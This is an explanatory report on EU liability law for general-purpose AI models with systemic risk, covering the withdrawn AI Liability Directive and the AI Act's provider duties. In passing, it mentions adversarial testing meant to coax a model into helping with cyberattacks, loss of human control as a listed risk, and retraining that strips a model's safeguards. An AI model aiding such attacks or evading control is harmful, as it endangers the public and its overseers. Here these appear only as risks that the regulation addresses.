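# Whether EU civil liability rules should cover providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

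## Civil liability and the AI Act's basic terms

Companies that develop large AI models often supply them to other companies, which build them into their own products. A bank might look for fraud with a tool that a software firm built on another company's language model. Suppose the developer trained the model badly, the tool mistakes a customer's ordinary payments for fraud, and the customer loses money. Can the customer recover the loss from the developer, with whom they never dealt, and should European Union law make that easier? The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024) includes a similar banking case. In this note, the Commission, which proposes EU laws, explained to national governments how its planned liability rules would work alongside its other laws on AI.

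The Commission has since withdrawn part of that plan, the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022, but the question is still open. It mainly concerns the developers of the most capable models, which the EU's 2024 AI Act classifies as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

Civil liability is one party's duty to compensate another for harm. The person harmed brings the claim and receives the money. An authority imposes a fine to punish a breach of the rules, whether or not anybody lost anything, and the money goes to the public budget. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. If the AI Office fined the developer in the banking case, the customer would be no better off. *European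 Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, raises this objection to relying on the Act alone.

The customer has a contract with the bank and may be able to sue for breach of it. The customer has no contract with the developer, so a claim against the developer has to rest on tort law, the general rules on harm that apply even without a contract.

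### What a claimant has to prove

Tort claims in Europe mostly depend on fault. The claimant has to prove that the defendant acted wrongfully, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the wrongful act caused the damage. The bank's customer could fail on any of these.

Fault means falling short of a duty of care, the standard of conduct the law expects. Sometimes a statute sets out the standard, but often a court has to decide after the event what a careful person would have done. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission set up in 2018, pointed out in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that this is difficult with new technology because nobody has yet settled what proper functioning looks like. For example, legislators and courts may need years to agree on how much testing a careful developer does before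 releasing a language model.

The damage must be of a kind that national law compensates. Every European legal system compensates bodily injury and physical damage to property. Protection is less certain for pure economic loss, such as the customer's, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. Some systems do not compensate it in tort at all, or do so only in limited cases, for instance where the defendant broke a specific rule of conduct.

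Causation is harder still, because an AI system splits the causal link into two parts. The developer's carelessness must have led to the wrong output, and the output must have led to the loss. The second part may be simple to prove, since the tool flagged the payments and the bank blocked them. In its proposal on *adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*, the European Commission (2022) considered that the first part could be "excessively difficult, if not impossible" for an injured person to prove.

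Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant still has to show damage and that the risk in question caused it. From the nineteenth century onwards, European legislators applied it to activities such as railways, motor vehicles and power lines, which they wanted to allow even though some harm would follow however carefully people ran them. In exchange, they often capped the compensation or required insurance. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* records that the EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024. Under these rules, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was at fault.

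The two kinds of claim can arise from one accident. In an example from the European Commission, a street-cleaning robot hits a pushchair and hurts the child. The parents can claim against the robot's manufacturer because the robot was defective, without showing that anyone was careless. They can also claim against the cleaning company if it was at fault. The bank's customer cannot use the product rules, because those rules do not count economic loss on its own as damage. That leaves a fault claim as the customer's main route against the developer, so the rules on proving fault still matter even though strict product liability now extends to software.

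### Burden of proof, disclosure and presumptions

A legally valid claim can still fail for lack of evidence. The burden of proof determines who loses when the court cannot tell what happened. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot will normally lose if it remains unclear whether the retailer's neglect or a hacker caused the accident. Courts in common-law countries require the claimant's account to be more than 50% likely, while those in most civil-law systems have traditionally required something close to certainty, so whether the same evidence is enough can depend on the member state.

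Legislators have two main ways to help a claimant without abandoning fault-based liability. One is disclosure of evidence, in which a court orders someone to hand over documents or data. The other is a rebuttable presumption, something the court assumes once set conditions are met, until the opponent disproves it. The Expert Group gives an invented example in which two self-driving cars collide and the injured owner asks the court to make the other owner produce her car's log. If she refuses, the court assumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself. The two tools work best together because an order to disclose has little force if refusing has no consequences.

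A general reversal of the burden of proof would go further, since the defendant would have to disprove fault or causation without the claimant first meeting any conditions. The Commission decided against a reversal in 2022 because it feared that the added liability risk would hamper innovation. It proposed only disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions.

Similar rules already exist. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) point out in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that in discrimination cases, once the claimant has made out a preliminary case, the defendant already has to prove that no discrimination took place. German courts presume that a grave medical error caused the patient's decline if that kind of error could have caused it.

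### Why AI makes proof hard

The first difficulty is opacity. If a smoke detector stays silent because of bad wiring, someone can open it and look. If the firmware is at fault, an expert has to read the code. If the behaviour came from machine learning, there may be no faulty line to find, and even an expensive analysis may not explain how the input led to the output. The claimant pays for that analysis before knowing whether the case is any good, so for a loss of a few thousand euros it may be sensible not to sue.

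Autonomy raises a different problem because it weakens the link between the developer's conduct and the system's later behaviour. A developer may have used the best knowledge available at launch, and the system may still respond badly to a situation nobody had tested, which makes it unclear where the fault lies. The Expert Group asked whether it could lie in the decision to release the system at all, but left the question open.

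The cause of the harm is also harder to identify when several companies are involved. The delivery robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have skipped an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have interfered, or teenagers may have jumped on it. In the banking case, the error could lie in the model, in the way the software firm adapted it, or in the data the bank fed in, but the customer sees only that the account is blocked. When the actual cause can't be determined, most European systems hold all the potential wrongdoers jointly liable, but in others the claimant gets nothing.

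The Commission described the problem in strong terms, but the Expert Group was more measured. It found that existing national law gives victims "at least basic protection", and that courts have long eased the burden of proof in hard cases such as medical malpractice. Its examples are hypothetical, so they show how a claim could fail but not how often claims do. The difficulty also depends on how much people leave to the AI system. If a bank employee reads the tool's warning and then decides to block the account, a court can examine that human decision, and the Commission saw no need for special rules in such cases.

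### Models, systems and the companies behind them

With several companies in the chain, a claimant needs to know which of them does what. The AI Act's terms for this start with the difference between a model and a system. A language model is a component, and a chatbot is an AI system that combines such a model with a user interface and whatever else it needs to work as a product. *Article 3*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many different systems. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

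The line between AI models and AI systems is not entirely clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derive from the definition of a system, so it is hard to divide duties between the two. The AI Act has this weakness too, since Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as a type of "AI model" but never defines "AI model" itself. This could make it harder for a court to decide whose mistake produced a bad output.

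The model provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The software firm that builds the fraud tool on that model is a downstream provider. The bank, which uses the tool in its business, is a deployer. The customer has none of these roles and is a third party.

A firm that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both the model provider and the downstream provider, so a claimant has one fewer company to sue. A firm that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission says that, as a rule of thumb, the retraining must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few modifications currently come near that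 threshold, so under the AI Act the original developer will usually remain responsible for the model.

The Act also has a category of high-risk AI systems, which is easy to confuse with systemic risk. A system is high-risk because of its use. It can fall into the category if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need outside assessment, such as some machinery or lifts. It can also do so if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or pricing life insurance, though the Act excludes some listed uses from the category. Systemic risk concerns the model itself, and refers to large-scale harm that could follow from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.

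An AI system can fall outside the Act's high-risk rules even if it runs on a model with systemic risk, one of the most powerful in the world. For example, a tool that universities use to catch cheating in exams is high-risk, but a bank's fraud detector built on the same model is not, because the Act expressly exempts fraud detection. The bank's customer may therefore be dealing with a model with systemic risk in a system that is not high-risk. The proposed directive would have let courts order disclosure only about high-risk systems, so that power would not have helped this customer.

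### EU law and 27 national laws

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result, and each state must adopt national rules to achieve it by a deadline. Because tort law rests on long national traditions, the Commission chose a directive for AI liability so that states could fit the new rules into their existing law.

Those traditions differ a good deal. EU law governs compensation for defective products and a few other matters, such as breaches of data protection and competition law, and leaves most of the rest to the member states. When the Expert Group compared national rules in 2019, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia generally presumed fault, while most other countries required the claimant to prove it. Spain gave claimants one year to sue, while others gave three to six. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies,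 so a single faulty model could lead to claims under a dozen national laws.

According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Axel Voss, the German MEP who steered the proposed directive through Parliament's legal affairs committee, spoke of "27 different liability laws" and suggested combining them. The proposal was much narrower, dealing with proof and leaving each country's definitions of fault and damage unchanged. The Expert Group had already warned, from experience with product liability, that harmonising only some aspects may not make outcomes uniform. Micallef Grimaud (2026), writing from legal practice in Malta, notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that liability for AI remains a matter of national law.

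The main dates, drawn largely from the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* timeline, are these:

- 2022: On 28 September the Commission proposes the AI Liability Directive, together with a revision of the Product Liability Directive.
- 2024: The AI Act enters into force on 1 August, with duties for providers of general-purpose models. The EU also adopts the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026.
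- 2025: The Commission announces in its annual work programme that it will withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdraws it in October. It never became law.
- 2026: On 22 October Socialist and Green MEPs call for new AI liability rules in a plenary debate, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports. The centre-right opposes them, and the Commission defends the withdrawal.

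## 2022: how the proposed AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission spent about four years preparing the proposed directive. In a February 2020 White Paper, which followed the Expert Group's 2019 report, it set out the aim of giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It kept to that aim and treated equal protection as a maximum as well as a minimum. It later rejected several ideas because they would have left victims of AI better off than victims of an ordinary machine.

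The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and it had asked for more in a resolution of 20 October 2020. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the resolution was the work of Axel Voss and called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Where liability still depended on fault, Parliament wanted to reverse the burden of proof.

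From October 2021 to January 2022 the European Commission held a public consultation, which drew 233 responses. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) records that 167 of the 227 respondents who answered the question thought victims could struggle to prove a claim over opaque and complex AI. Even among businesses, more agreed than disagreed. Respondents disagreed over the remedy. Among citizens, 77% wanted uniform strict liability across the EU, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and 63% opposed shifting the burden of proof to defendants. Respondents selected themselves, so the figures reflect the views of interested parties, not of Europeans in general. Authorities from only five member states took part, and most governments preferred to wait for a text.

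### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The Commission compared three options:

- Option 1 would make proof easier, through disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions.
- Option 2 would add strict liability for businesses that operate especially risky AI, such as autonomous drones or vehicles, possibly with compulsory insurance.
- Option 3 would start with easier proof and review later whether to add strict liability and insurance.

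Officials scored the three options on six criteria. Options 1 and 3 tied on 24 points, and Option 2 came last with 21 because it scored one point lower on each of legal certainty, coherence with other law and proportionality. All three got the same score for preventing gaps in compensation, which is odd, because the European Commission wrote elsewhere in the report that strict liability could do this "even more effectively" than easier proof. An extra point would still have left Option 2 last, but the scores alone are a weak basis for choosing between the options.

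The Commission's written reasons are more persuasive. Few of the products that might justify strict liability were on the market in 2022, so they were hard to define precisely. Companies need a precise definition to know, before they launch a product, whether they must buy insurance. Insurers also had little accident data for setting premiums, and nobody knew whether victims would still go uncompensated once proof became easier. The Commission rejected Parliament's reversed burden of proof partly because that rule would have favoured victims of AI over other victims, and partly because the Commission doubted that such a departure from national law was politically feasible.

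Options 1 and 3 had the same score, so the choice between them was political. Option 3 kept strict liability under consideration, which gave Parliament and the citizens who had asked for it part of what they wanted.

This decision had a limited effect on companies that only develop AI, because the strict liability in option 2 would have applied to businesses that operate AI in ways that could seriously harm the public, especially people's life, health or property. The developer of a recruitment tool or a language model would have stayed under fault-based liability and the product rules either way.

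### The expected economic gain

The Commission expected option 3 to add between EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The consultancy Deloitte had estimated for the Commission that EUR 10.2 billion to EUR 21.3 billion of the market would face problems from uncertain and differing liability rules that year. The Commission assumed that the directive would increase the value of this part of the market by 5%, which gives roughly EUR 510 million to EUR 1.07 billion.

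The 5% figure is the weak point. It came from Deloitte's estimate of how packages combining easier proof with strict liability would affect cross-border trade in six kinds of AI product and service, but the Commission had decided to put off strict liability. The Commission replied that most of the gain would come from greater legal certainty, which easier proof would also bring. That is plausible, but Deloitte had not assessed easier proof alone.

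The expected costs were small. The Commission expected the directive to raise liability insurance premiums across the EU by EUR 5 million to EUR 16 million a year, on a total of about EUR 42 billion. A claimant would save around EUR 2,000 a case, mainly on technical experts, and a defendant would spend EUR 200 to EUR 1,600 more. These figures rest largely on assumptions, because the Commission knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen.

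### Which claims the directive covered: Article 1

Suppose the directive had become law. A software company sells employers a system that ranks CVs. It trained the system on the past decisions of engineering firms that had hired mostly men. An employer sets the system to automatically reject everyone outside the top 20. A well-qualified woman is ranked 140th and rejected, and she wants compensation from the software company.

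This example is invented, but the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) describes a similar case. In it, a person who misses out on a job because of discriminatory recruitment software cannot claim under the product liability rules and has to rely on national liability law, with help from the proposed directive.

Article 1 limited the directive to non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system. The damage had to result from the system's output or from its failure to produce an output it should have. The applicant's claim fits, since she has no contract with the software company, accuses it of carelessness and attributes her damage to a ranking the system produced. The damage also had to occur after the deadline for member states to adopt their national rules, set at two years after the directive's entry into force.

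The employer's settings matter because the proposed directive would not have covered cases where a person made the decision and the AI only gave advice. If a recruiter had looked at all 200 CVs alongside the ranking and then rejected the applicant, the applicant would have had to rely on ordinary national law. The case is harder if the recruiter read only the top 20, because the recruiter then made no decision about the applicant, who was ranked 140th. The applicant would have had a good argument that the system rejected her, but the proposal did not settle the point.

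To win, she has to establish four things:

1. The company breached a duty of care, here by training the system on poor data.
2. The poor data affected her ranking.
3. The ranking led to her rejection and her loss.
4. National law compensates that kind of loss.

Article 3 would have helped her prove the breach, and Article 4 would have let the court presume that the breach affected the ranking. She would still have had to prove that the ranking caused her loss and that her national law compensates that loss. Member states differ on whether they compensate harm such as discrimination.

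Member states could have kept or adopted rules that were more generous to claimants. The directive would also have let an insurer that had paid a victim bring the claim in the victim's place, and let representative bodies sue on behalf of many people at once. Collective claims could have mattered in recruitment, where one faulty system may reject thousands of applicants who each lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

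### Getting hold of the evidence: Article 3

The draft AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to document how they had built them, but gave injured people no right to see the documents. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let a court order their disclosure. It would have applied only to high-risk systems, because the Commission did not want to oblige other companies to keep records on the same scale. Recruitment was on the draft Act's high-risk list, so the applicant could have used Article 3.

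She could do so before deciding whether to sue, but she would first have to ask the software company for the evidence. If it refused, she could go to court, where she would need enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. This might be the hardest step for her, because she knows her own qualifications and how quickly the rejection came, but probably not who else applied or how they ranked. Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, notes that an opaque system may express discrimination subtly, so outsiders may see little sign of it. The proposal did not define plausibility, and courts in different countries could have asked for different amounts of evidence.

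If the court agreed, it could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, which for this claim might be the records describing the training data but not the whole design of the system. The court would also have to protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who could read the documents or attend the hearing. It could order the company to preserve evidence. If she was not suing the employer, she would have to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the software company before the court could order the employer to disclose any useful logs it held. A court could not order disclosure from a business that had no duties under the AI Act.

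The company could refuse the applicant's first letter without penalty. But if it defied a court order to disclose evidence after she had sued, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the company withheld its records on the training data, the court would presume that the data fell below the required standard. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence of its own.

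The presumption covered only evidence that the defendant had "at its disposal", so it did not help where a company had never made the records. The European Commission recognised that missing records could prevent a victim from proving a breach. An authority could fine the company for poor documentation, but that failure did not trigger the presumption of causation. A company that kept no records could therefore be in a better position against this applicant than one that kept records and hid them.

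### Which breaches counted: Article 4(2)

For most defendants, the breach could be of any duty in EU or national law that was directly meant to prevent the damage. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4(2) replaced this with a closed list taken from the draft AI Act. A provider's breach counted only if:

- the training, validation or testing data did not meet the Act's quality criteria;
- the design did not meet the Act's transparency requirements;
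- the design did not allow people to oversee the system effectively while it was in use;
- the system was not accurate, robust or secure enough for its purpose; or
- the provider did not immediately correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules.

The applicant relies on the first item. She would have to prove the breach from the documents, unless the company had refused to disclose them and the court had therefore presumed the breach. In deciding whether the company had complied, the court would also consider the steps the company had taken to manage risks and the results of those steps.

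The Commission kept the list closed because the draft Act was meant to fully harmonise the requirements for high-risk systems. This gave providers some certainty, but if a provider was careless in a way the list did not cover, the victim could still sue under national law only without the presumption. Article 4(3) set a separate test for companies using high-risk systems, such as the employer, which could be at fault for ignoring the instructions for use or feeding in irrelevant data.

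### The three conditions for presuming causation: Article 4(1)

Even after establishing a breach, the applicant would not get the presumption automatically. Article 4(1) set three conditions.

First, the duty the company breached had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The Commission's impact assessment treats the rules on training data as a safeguard against discrimination, so the applicant should meet this condition. She would not meet it by showing that the company had failed to file paperwork with an authority, or had broken a rule meant to prevent physical injury.

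The second condition was that it had to be "reasonably likely" that the breach had influenced the output. The applicant can point out that the company trained the system mainly on data about successful men, and that the system then ranked her near the bottom although she was well qualified. She does not have to show how it weighed each part of her CV. If the only fault in the data were some wrongly dated records of warehouse jobs, the link to an engineering application would be much weaker, and the court could refuse the presumption.

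Under the third condition, the applicant would have had to prove that the output gave rise to the damage. The automatic cut-off would have made it easy to show that the ranking led to her rejection. Financial loss would have been harder to prove, because there were 200 applicants and she might not have got the job even with a fair ranking. The directive left the calculation of damages to national law, so the value of a lost chance would have depended on where she sued.

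If she met all three conditions, the court would presume that the poor data had caused the low ranking. Under Article 4(1), the presumption covered only the link between the breach and the AI system's output, so a claimant would still have to prove the link between the output and the damage. Some of the European Commission's summaries suggested a broader presumption. In its answers to the public, the Commission said that a court could presume that the breach "caused the damage".

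### When the presumption did not apply: Article 4(4) to (7)

The rules differed between high-risk systems and others. For a high-risk system, the presumption applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. The software company might argue that it had handed over its records and that any competent expert could trace the effect of the training data. The applicant could reply that she could not afford an expert. According to the Commission's impact assessment, victims in AI cases had to advance on average about EUR 4,100 more for technical expertise than victims in other cases.

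Under this exception, better disclosure by the company would have made it easier for the claimant to prove the breach, but would have weakened her case for the presumption. The Commission intended this to reward companies that kept good records and disclosed them. For a claimant with little money, much would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonably accessible".

For a system that was not high-risk, the presumption in Article 4(5) applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation, for instance because nobody could explain how the system worked. The bank customer whose payments a fraud detector blocked could have faced this difficulty. According to the impact assessment, the draft AI Act contained no particular requirements for these systems that a court could treat as duties of care, so the claimant would have had to rely on another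 duty, such as the general duty of care in national law.

Article 4(6) protected people who used AI privately. Someone who bought a household robot would not face the presumption for just switching it on, but might if they interfered with how it operated.

Under Article 4(7), every defendant could rebut the presumption. The software company could retrain the system on balanced data and rerun the same applications. If the applicant still came 140th, perhaps because she lacked a licence the job required, the company would have shown that the poor data did not cause her low ranking. The company can run this test much more easily than she can, which is the main argument for making it disprove causation once she has established the breach.

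### The later review: Article 5

Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the directive five years after the deadline for national rules, or seven years after the directive entered into force. The review would have covered the effects of Articles 3 and 4, whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability, and whether they needed insurance. In the meantime, the Commission would have collected information on accidents, court cases and the insurance market.

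Even if Parliament and the member states had adopted the proposal within two years, the review would not have been due until about 2031, seven years later. The delay would have given insurers time to gather data, but AI could have changed a lot in that time. The review would have required the Commission to report on strict liability, but not to propose it.

### Why general-purpose models were missing

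None of these articles mentions general-purpose models, because Article 2 took its definitions of "AI system", "high-risk AI system", "provider" and "user" from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had no rules for such models. The proposal attached its main duties to systems with particular uses, but a language model can be used for many purposes, such as ranking CVs, writing software and answering medical questions.

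Because the directive borrowed the AI Act's definitions, companies would not have to learn a second set of categories, and a breach of the safety rules could serve directly as evidence in a civil claim. But this also tied the directive to a draft still under negotiation, so any gap in the Act's categories became a gap in the directive. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) described the liability proposals and the AI Act as "inherently intertwined".

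Most of the Commission's examples were of another kind. Its impact assessment discusses the street-cleaning robot and a robot that helps autistic children at school, each made up of several AI components. The Commission considered whether victims could sue the suppliers of those components, and concluded that in principle they could, under fault-based liability. However, these were specialised parts, such as a vision system for a robot, and the claimant would have to show that a particular part had malfunctioned because of its supplier's fault. The Commission published the proposal in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and general-purpose models became familiar to the public.

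The proposal did not exempt the developer of a general-purpose model, since Article 4 could apply to any defendant at fault, but it contained no duties written for such developers. If the CV-ranking company had built its product on another firm's language model, the biased data might have been in that model, but the closed list in Article 4(2) applied to the provider of the finished high-risk system. By July 2024, when the Commission services circulated a version of the proposal adapted to the final AI Act, the Act included rules for general-purpose models.

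## 2023 to 2026: the AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models entered the AI Act during its negotiation. National governments agreed their position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to extend some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed binding duties for developers of "foundation models", its name for large models that other companies build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European developers and asked for codes of conduct instead.

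In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a compromise that would require every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, and providers of models with systemic risk to test and secure them as well. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the duties differ because models with systemic risk need stricter control. The Act sets out the extra duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

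### Which models carry systemic risk: Articles 51 and 52

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", whether the company offers it as a download, through an online interface or inside a product. The Act's articles set no numerical threshold for generality. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, points to models with at least a billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) trained on a large amount of data, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead use computation, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, images or video.

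Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the companies that build on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), a note to national governments about the proposed directive, repeats the Act's examples, which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and the spread of discriminatory content.

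One customer's frozen bank account is far too small a harm to count as a systemic risk. If hundreds of banks used tools built on the same faulty model, the harm might be large enough, but the provider could still argue that misreading payments is not a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities.

In practice, a simpler test decides most cases. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that does a million billion of them a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

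The threshold is still 10^25, as it was in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

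The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless Parliament or the national governments object. If a future liability law applied to "models with systemic risk", the Commission could therefore widen or narrow the group of potential defendants without anyone amending that law. A threshold that stays fixed as training runs grow will cover models well behind the most advanced ones, which the definition was meant to single out.

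A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but must base the argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

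The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a popular model could qualify even if it was trained with relatively little computing power. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a claimant would not have to prove the classification.

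### What every model provider must document: Article 53

Four duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and on the results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
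- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting authors and publishers who opt out of having their work mined for data.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

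Only the training summary is public. The information for downstream providers could still matter a lot in a lawsuit, because it shows what the developer told its customers. If the developer warned the software firm that its model handled payment data badly and the firm used it for fraud detection anyway, the firm bears more of the blame. The developer bears more if it knew about the problem and didn't tell the firm. But the Act gives this information to the software firm, and the bank's customer has no right to see it.

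In an example from the European Commission, a company sells recruiters a search tool that runs on a chatbot. The company is entitled to information about the underlying model's training data, which it may need to meet the Act's data requirements for high-risk systems. This partly addresses the problem of the CV-ranking company whose bias came from somebody else's model.

In July 2026 the EU strengthened this part of the Act by amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus requires a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Authorities can fine companies that fail to do so. However, the Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, so the recruitment company cannot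 yet rely on this requirement. The requirement does not apply to a fraud detector, which is outside the high-risk category.

### Testing, incidents and security: Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted under Article 56 and the Commission published in July 2025, explains what these duties involve. Its Safety and Security chapter matters here mainly because of the documents that providers produce under it.

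*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the general-purpose AI code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

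Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The Framework must also record who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the arrangements work. A claimant who could read the Framework would at least know whose decisions to ask about.

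The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into helping with a cyberattack. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the provider must do this before first placing the model on the market, and can use its own staff or outsiders. Under the Code, the results go into a Model Report, which the provider sends to the AI Office by the time of release. The report would help a court judge fault by showing what the provider knew about the model at release.

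The Code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission also lists threats to fundamental rights. The company compares each risk with limits it set in advance and explains in its Model Report why it found the remaining risk acceptable. If the report showed that the company had released a model despite its exceeding the company's own limit for cyberattacks, a victim of such an attack would have very strong evidence of carelessness.

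The provider must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The provider must send further reports until it has resolved the incident, and keep the records for at least five years. These records would give a court a dated account of the cause, written soon after the event. There would probably be no such record of the bank customer's loss, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention purely financial loss.

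A company's cybersecurity must cover both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Under the Code, each company states which kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including outside thieves and its own staff, and describes its defences. If criminals stole a model and used it for fraud, these records would help show whether the company had left it poorly protected.

This material is more useful in one respect than the records in the proposed directive's recruitment example, because it covers release decisions as well as data and design. But companies write most of it about themselves, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to write cautiously. The records go to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary of the Framework and Model Reports. The proposed directive's presumption could also have applied only to breaches of duties meant to protect individuals,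 and it is disputed whether Article 55 has that purpose.

Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, but only a standard would create a legal presumption that they comply. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes for general-purpose models by a formal implementing act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". A provider sued for carelessness could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but a national court would still have to decide whether the provider had been careful enough.

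### Who is responsible for a modified or unreleased model

Under the guidelines of July 2025, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, the rule of thumb is that a company retraining someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^25 of its own, which is itself enough to train a model with systemic risk. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25.

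This keeps small firms from having to run safety evaluations for a model they barely changed. It is a weaker guide to blame, because the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't show how dangerous the change was. A firm can remove a model's safeguards with a little retraining, and it would have no duties under Articles 53 and 55. A national court could still find the firm at fault under ordinary tort law, but a liability rule that relied on the Act's definition of a provider would cover the original developer and not this firm.

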